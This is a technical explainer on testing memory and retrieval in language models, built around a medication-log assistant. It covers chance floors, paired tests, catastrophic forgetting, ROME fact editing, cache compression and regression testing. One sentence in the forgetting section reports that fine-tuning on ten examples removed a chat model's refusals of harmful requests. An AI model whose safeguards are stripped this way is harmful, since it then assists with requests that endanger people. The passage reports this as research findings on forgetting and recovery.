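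After 400 extra training steps on a related task with word labels, Sparse Delta Memory's accuracy on texts of 4,000 tokens rose from 18% to 99%, and Gated DeltaNet's rose from 5% to 93%. On texts of 32,000 tokens, four times as long as the longest in that training, Sparse Delta Memory reached only 30% and Gated DeltaNet 2%, compared with 87% for full attention. Training can therefore remove one cause of failure but leave another, such as a state too small for long texts.

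Some collisions help a memory replace old values. When the same item received several values in turn, the updates reused the same slots far more often than chance would predict, and Sparse Delta Memory returned the latest value in 47 of 48 trials. Forcing all writes apart might improve memory for different patients but make it harder to replace a patient's old dose, so a test needs to cover both keeping items separate and updating them.

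Labels can also overlap without being the same. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) describes a task with multi-token labels, where one label may be the beginning of another or share part of it. In a medication log, "Ana" and "Ana Ruiz" would test whether the model can tell where a name ends.

Similar values can also make retrieval harder. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) gave three models repeated updates to a person's mood, occupation, favourite colour or favourite animal, then asked for the latest value. They tested each model at full precision and with its weights rounded to 4 bits. With 64 values, rounding cut Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 81% to 68%. When the values were numbers, such as temperatures, rounding did not reduce accuracy. They conclude that rounding weakens the model's resistance to interference from values with similar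 meanings, but words and numbers also differ in other ways.

### Floors and shortcuts

A tester can adapt these experiments to the medication-log assistant. Suppose a log lists eight patients and gives each one five doses in turn, with all 40 doses different. If the question asks for Ana's latest dose, the floor depends on what the model can do without combining name and order:

| What the model knows | Chance of a right answer |
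|---|---|
| Only which doses appear in the log | 1/40 = 2.5% |
| Which doses are the latest, but not whose they are | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Which doses are Ana's, but not their order | 1/5 = 20% |
| That the answer is one of Ana's last two doses | 1/2 = 50% |

Guessing among $K$ equally likely values is right $1/K$ of the time. A score of 45% would be far above random guessing but could come from a model that encodes only roughly when each dose appeared. Values that repeat in the log raise these baseline scores further.

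Distractors should reuse the patients' names. If they contain only unfamiliar names, the model can learn to ignore them without remembering which entry is correct. In Boesch and Wee's decoy test, the first entry for each label was the right one. Their ordinary curriculum worked for only 3 of 10 seeds in one network and 1 of 10 in another. Gradually lengthening the gap raised both to 9 of 10.

*Re-pairing* tests for another shortcut, favouring a dose because of its position or because it is common. Like a role swap, it keeps the same names and doses but changes who gets what. The tester then counts how often the model still gives the original answer, as a model using this shortcut would. One of Boesch and Wee's networks was 99.8% accurate on the original pairs and gave the original answers 2.4% of the time after re-pairing. On the decoy task, a network without the short convolution gave the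 original answers 12.8% of the time both before and after re-pairing, so its accuracy didn't come from following the pairs.

The answer format can also hide the cause of an error. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B questions about changing preferences in two formats, and it was about equally accurate in both. Old preferences made up 82% of its errors when it wrote its own answer, but 29% when it chose from a list. The tester should therefore have the network write its own answers and record whether each error is an old dose, another patient's dose, an invented dose or no answer.

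### Seeds and paired trials

Anyone training a network for such a test should use several seeds and report each result. In Boesch and Wee's first three seeds, letting the memory fade appeared to lower accuracy by 32 percentage points. After 20 seeds, the difference had shrunk to 4 points and was no longer distinguishable from chance. Averages are especially misleading when some seeds solve the task and others learn nothing. If a method works for one seed in ten, three seeds will all fail 73% of the time.

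For a finished model, the tester should draw several random sets of logs instead. To compare two versions of the model, the tester should give both the same questions, as Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati did. With 64 values, Qwen answered 40 questions correctly only at full precision and 2 only after rounding. A paired test gave a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-10}$, meaning that a split this uneven would almost never occur if rounding had no effect. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated gave 0.0005, which is much weaker evidence from the same data.

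Pooling all difficulty levels would have hidden most of the drop in accuracy. Across all questions, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%, because most questions were easy at either precision.

### Separate curves for load, distance and similarity

A single score also can't show what makes retrieval fail. The tester should change one source of difficulty at a time and plot a curve for each:

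| Curve | What changes | What stays the same | Likely cause of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Load** | 1, 4, 16 or 64 old doses for Ana | Log length and distance from the right entry to the question | Old doses compete for attention, or a fixed-size state is full |
| **Distance with filler** | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of unrelated text after the right entry | Number of doses and total length | Stored information fades or becomes harder to find |
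| **Distance with competitors** | The same amounts of text, made up of other patients' doses | Ana's doses and total length | Other entries overwrite the right one or draw attention away from it |
| **Similarity** | Other patients' names share nothing with Ana's, share a first name or differ by one letter | Number of patients and length of names in tokens | The keys for different patients are too close together |

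The tester can keep the total length fixed by moving unrelated text from before the correct entry to after it. The longest log and the answer must together fit within the model's context limit. The tester should also measure the load curve again with questions about the first dose, since a model can retrieve well from one end of a sequence and poorly from the other.

Accuracy that is at its lowest level from the start needs a different explanation from accuracy that falls gradually. If the assistant fails even with one old dose and a short log, the tester should first check the prompt and the scoring on a log with a single entry. If the assistant passes that test, the model may never have learned to choose between entries, in which case a larger memory wouldn't help. With a fixed-state model, the tester can try training on varied gaps before concluding that the state is too small.

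## Repeating the tests after fine-tuning, editing or cache compression

A test result applies only to the weights and settings the tester used, but developers often change a model afterwards. They may fine-tune it (train it further on new data), edit its weights to change a single fact, or compress the keys and values it stores while processing input. Any of these changes can make the model fail test items it passed before, including items unrelated to the change.

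### Catastrophic interference

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving 1, such as 3 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on problems involving 2. The network learned the new problems but quickly lost the ability to solve the old ones. This effect is called *catastrophic interference*, or catastrophic forgetting. Because it results from changes to the weights, it can affect every later input, whereas competition between entries in a log affects only answers about that log.

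It happens because different facts share the same weights. As in the key-value memories described earlier, correcting the output for one input also changes the output for any input that overlaps with it, so the damage tends to be greatest for old inputs that resemble the new ones.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid overwriting older knowledge by having two complementary learning systems, a hippocampus that stores new events quickly and a cortex that learns slowly. The hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which mixes them with what it already knows. In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) describes research linking this replay particularly to slow-wave sleep.

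Ordinary fine-tuning has no such replay, but developers can add it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised changes in their predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models with little spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

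### How much fine-tuning costs

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions, item by item, on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and generally lower in larger models. Part of the apparent forgetting came from the answer format, since some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs.

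Harmon and colleagues also correct for lucky guesses. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, they subtract

$$\frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}})$$

from the share of items lost. In their example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of items are lost. The formula subtracts 2%, which leaves 8%, although the paper gives about 6%. The correction may also be too small. About 6.7% of the items were lucky guesses before training, and if the model still guesses on them, it will get three quarters of them wrong. That would account for 5% of all items instead of 2%.

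The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can greatly affect how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one new task and tested it on four others. At the lowest rate, the model gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97% of its previously correct answers on the others. At a rate 100 times higher, it lost 2 points on the new task and kept 33% of those answers.

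### Erased or out of reach

When a model no longer gives a fact, the fact may be gone from the weights, or the model may still store it but fail to retrieve it. Three kinds of test help distinguish these cases.

The first is relearning. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people, then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 training steps. After this training, the researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got about 96% right. The retraining hadn't supplied those answers, so most of the facts had survived.

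In another of their experiments, training on ten examples cut a chat model's rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%. The restored rate is weaker evidence of recovery because a model that refused every request would score just as well.

Testers can also measure how quickly the model relearns old facts. If it needs 20 steps to relearn them but 100 to learn comparable facts it has never seen, relearning takes 80% fewer steps. The comparison with new facts is essential because a fine-tuned model may quickly learn any fact in a familiar format.

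The second test probes the layer that used to hold the information, first with the old probe and then with a retrained one, as with unfamiliar inputs. If only the retrained probe works, the information has survived, but any monitor that relies on the old probe also needs retraining. For facts stored in the weights, the test is valid only if the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

Finally, the tester can give the model a richer cue, such as a few worked examples or a list of possible answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an apparent loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions in all 12 fine-tuned versions tested. Asking the same questions in a more restricted answer format turned the loss into a gain of 1.7 points. A list of answers also raises the score a model can get by guessing, so the original and modified models need the same list.

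Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found both kinds of loss in the same models. In a small transformer, training on new facts moved the representations of old facts in a shared direction that favoured the new answers. At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of the old facts, but for 86% of the old facts it still ranked the right answer first among the answers from the old set. Much of the shared shift later reversed without retraining on old facts, while smaller changes to the representations of individual facts built up and caused lasting losses.

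They then tracked 422 facts in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model that initially recalled 87% of them. A change to a weight matrix can be split into simple patterns of different sizes, and they removed the largest pattern from the change to each matrix:

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | After removing the largest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
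| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Most of the lost facts were therefore still in the weights, even in the runs on real products, where recall never recovered by itself. The edit also removed some new learning. After 400 training steps on invented people, it cut recall of the new facts from 90% to 40%.

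Recall can fall and then partly recover during training, so the tester should measure it at several points as well as on the final model. If none of the three tests recovers a fact, it is more likely to have been erased, but a better cue or probe might still find it.

### Does a network remember every training error?

The theorem about linear layers mentioned earlier seems to suggest that nothing is ever erased. After $N$ steps of gradient descent, a layer's weights are

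$$W = W_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n^{\top} e_n$$

where $W_0$ holds the starting weights, $x_n$ is a training input and $e_n$ is the error signal at that step. Gershman and colleagues conclude that such layers never forget, although they may lose access to what they learned.

The formula includes every training step, but the network stores only their total. Suppose a layer has a single weight that starts at 0. Training on one fact raises it by 0.5, and training on a later fact lowers it by 0.5. The weight is back at 0, so the first fact can't be recovered from it. The theorem therefore allows old facts to survive but doesn't guarantee that any particular one will.

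Fine-tuning may make even an intact contribution hard to retrieve, because it also changes the earlier layers that produce a layer's input. The same question may then give that layer a different input than before.

### Editing a single fact

Developers can change one fact without general fine-tuning. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a feed-forward matrix as a key-value memory. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it works roughly like this:

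1. Record the activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower" in several contexts, and average them to get a key $k$.
2. Search for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Rome".
3. Change the matrix so that $k$ returns $v$.

In its simplest form, the third step is the delta rule described earlier, applied at full strength. ROME modifies this rule to limit the effect on other common keys, but any key that overlaps with the edited one can still return a different value than before. Meng and colleagues' test set, CounterFact, therefore includes paraphrases of the edited fact and other subjects that shared the old answer. The paraphrases should give the new answer, while the other subjects should keep the old one. For example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. After an edit to a drug's maximum dose, the tester should check drugs with similar names, drugs of the same class and drugs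 that had the same maximum before the edit.

Side effects can accumulate over many edits. Under the simple rule, if all keys have length 1, every pair has a cosine of 0.05, and every edit aims for the same change in output, then 20 edits shift the output for an unedited fact by $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of that change. With random keys in 4,096 dimensions, 20 edits would typically shift it by only about 7% of the intended change, and 1,000 edits by about 50%. A hundred successful edits to unrelated facts are therefore weak evidence about the effect of editing facts about a hundred similar drugs.

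In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported that models edited repeatedly with ROME or a related method forgot gradually at first, then collapsed abruptly. The models lost both earlier edits and general abilities. After each batch of edits, the tester should therefore repeat the tests for all previous batches.

### Compressing the attention cache

A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *cache* to avoid recomputing them. For an 8-billion-parameter model reading 128,000 tokens, the cache can use more memory than the weights, as Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) note in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*. Compression methods save space by discarding entries, merging them or storing them less precisely. This could cause collisions like those von Strauss found with coarsely rounded activations.

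A method that discards entries has to predict which ones the model will need, and many tests make this easy by showing it the question first. Luo and colleagues compared methods with and without this advantage. Without compression, Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.3% on a set of retrieval tasks. The table shows scores for two methods after they discarded 90% of the cache:

| Method | Question hidden during compression | Question visible |
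|---|---|---|
| TOVA | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| SnapKV | 7.7% | 23.0% |

SnapKV keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last 64 tokens, so a question placed there influences which entries it keeps. KeyDiff, which keeps entries with unusual keys regardless of the question, scored 66.3%. Its advantage was smaller on natural text, where other methods sometimes scored higher. *KVzip* (2025) also found that a cache compressed for one question worked poorly for later ones. If users will ask several questions about a document, the test needs to compress the cache before presenting any of them.

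Merging creates a different problem because it can make entries impossible to tell apart. If a cache replaces Ana's key (1, 0) and Ben's key (0, 1) with their average, (0.5, 0.5), both names match the merged key equally well, so a query can't recover which dose belongs to whom. Xie proposes a method that merges related entries and favours the most recent value, but the reported experiments used a version that only reduces attention to outdated entries, so they don't test merging.

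Some methods condense cache entries rather than just deleting them. In *AbridgeKV* (2026), a model stored blocks of its reasoning in a few learned tokens and later recalled a planted four-digit number 73% of the time, compared with 98% with the full cache. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports 94% accuracy at recalling a 64-digit number with a cache one fifth of the original size, compared with 99% uncompressed and 18% for the best method that discarded entries. All the methods succeeded when the number was in the most recent text, because they kept that text unchanged. Tests should therefore also put the answer in text that the method compresses.

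As with fine-tuning, a failure after cache compression may mean that the information is missing or that the model doesn't retrieve it. In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) found that invented answers rose sharply at around 90% compression, when the words needed for the answer disappeared from every attention head. This threshold isn't universal, since Luo and colleagues found a steadier decline for KeyDiff on a Llama model, from 94% with 25% of the cache removed to 68% with 90% removed.

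Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVDiagnosis*, examined 12,520 cases in which compression turned a right answer wrong. In 63% of them, much of the relevant text was missing from the typical attention head. They also studied 96 failures in which the relevant text was still available but received less than half its usual attention. Multiplying its attention weights by four before normalisation corrected 28 of these answers, while boosting the same number of other positions corrected 6. A model can therefore fail to retrieve information that is still available, but only 0.8% of all the failures fitted this pattern alone.

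### A paired regression test

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. It should be *paired*, like the earlier comparison of a model before and after rounding, and count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when both counts are large. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, 3.56% of items went from right to wrong after fine-tuning and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

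Two versions can also have similar average scores but fail on different items. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, SnapKV averaged 84.8 and TOVA 85.7, but in 11 of 12 comparisons, at most 39% of the items that either method broke were broken by both. A developer who replaces one method with the other therefore needs to rerun the test.

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Save the old version's results.** Keep its answers, the prompts, the scoring program and the activations needed for probes. Items the old version got wrong should stay in the test, since they are needed to count gains.
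2. **Choose the near neighbours in advance.** After fine-tuning, these are inputs similar to the new training data. After an edit, they are similar subjects. After compression, they are questions that depend on the compressed entries, especially when other entries resemble them.
3. **Run the old version twice.** If it chooses words partly at random, some answers will change even though the model hasn't. The number that change is the baseline for the comparison.
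4. **Change one thing at a time.** Luo and colleagues found that switching the software that computes attention cut an uncompressed model's average score from 89.7% to 61.1%.
5. **Count losses and gains separately.** Report them for all items, for the near neighbours and for the rest.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes its medication assistant on guidance for a new blood thinner. Of 1,000 test items, 100 involve similar drugs. The update loses 40 items and gains 35:

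| Items | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar drugs (100) | 90 | 28 | 2 | 64 |
| Everything else (900) | 810 | 12 | 33 | 831 |
| **All items (1,000)** | **900** | **40** | **35** | **895** |

Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.5%. McNemar's test, which checks whether losses and gains differ by more than chance would explain, gives a p-value of about 0.64. The average therefore shows no clear change, even though 75 items changed. If two runs of the old version differ on only 15 items, random variation is unlikely to explain all 75.

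The breakdown shows that accuracy on similar drugs falls from 90% to 64%. The p-value for 28 losses against 2 gains is about one in a million. The hospital should reject the update even though the assistant improved on everything else.

The developer can then use relearning, probes and richer cues to find out whether the assistant still holds the information it seems to have lost. If replay is part of the repair, it should cover several kinds of task. When Cho and colleagues replayed one earlier task, accuracy on tasks outside the replay still fell by 4.0 points, compared with 4.3 points without replay. When they replayed four tasks, it rose by 1.1 points. After the repair, the tester needs new test items about similar drugs, because a model trained on the 28 failures may have learned only those answers.
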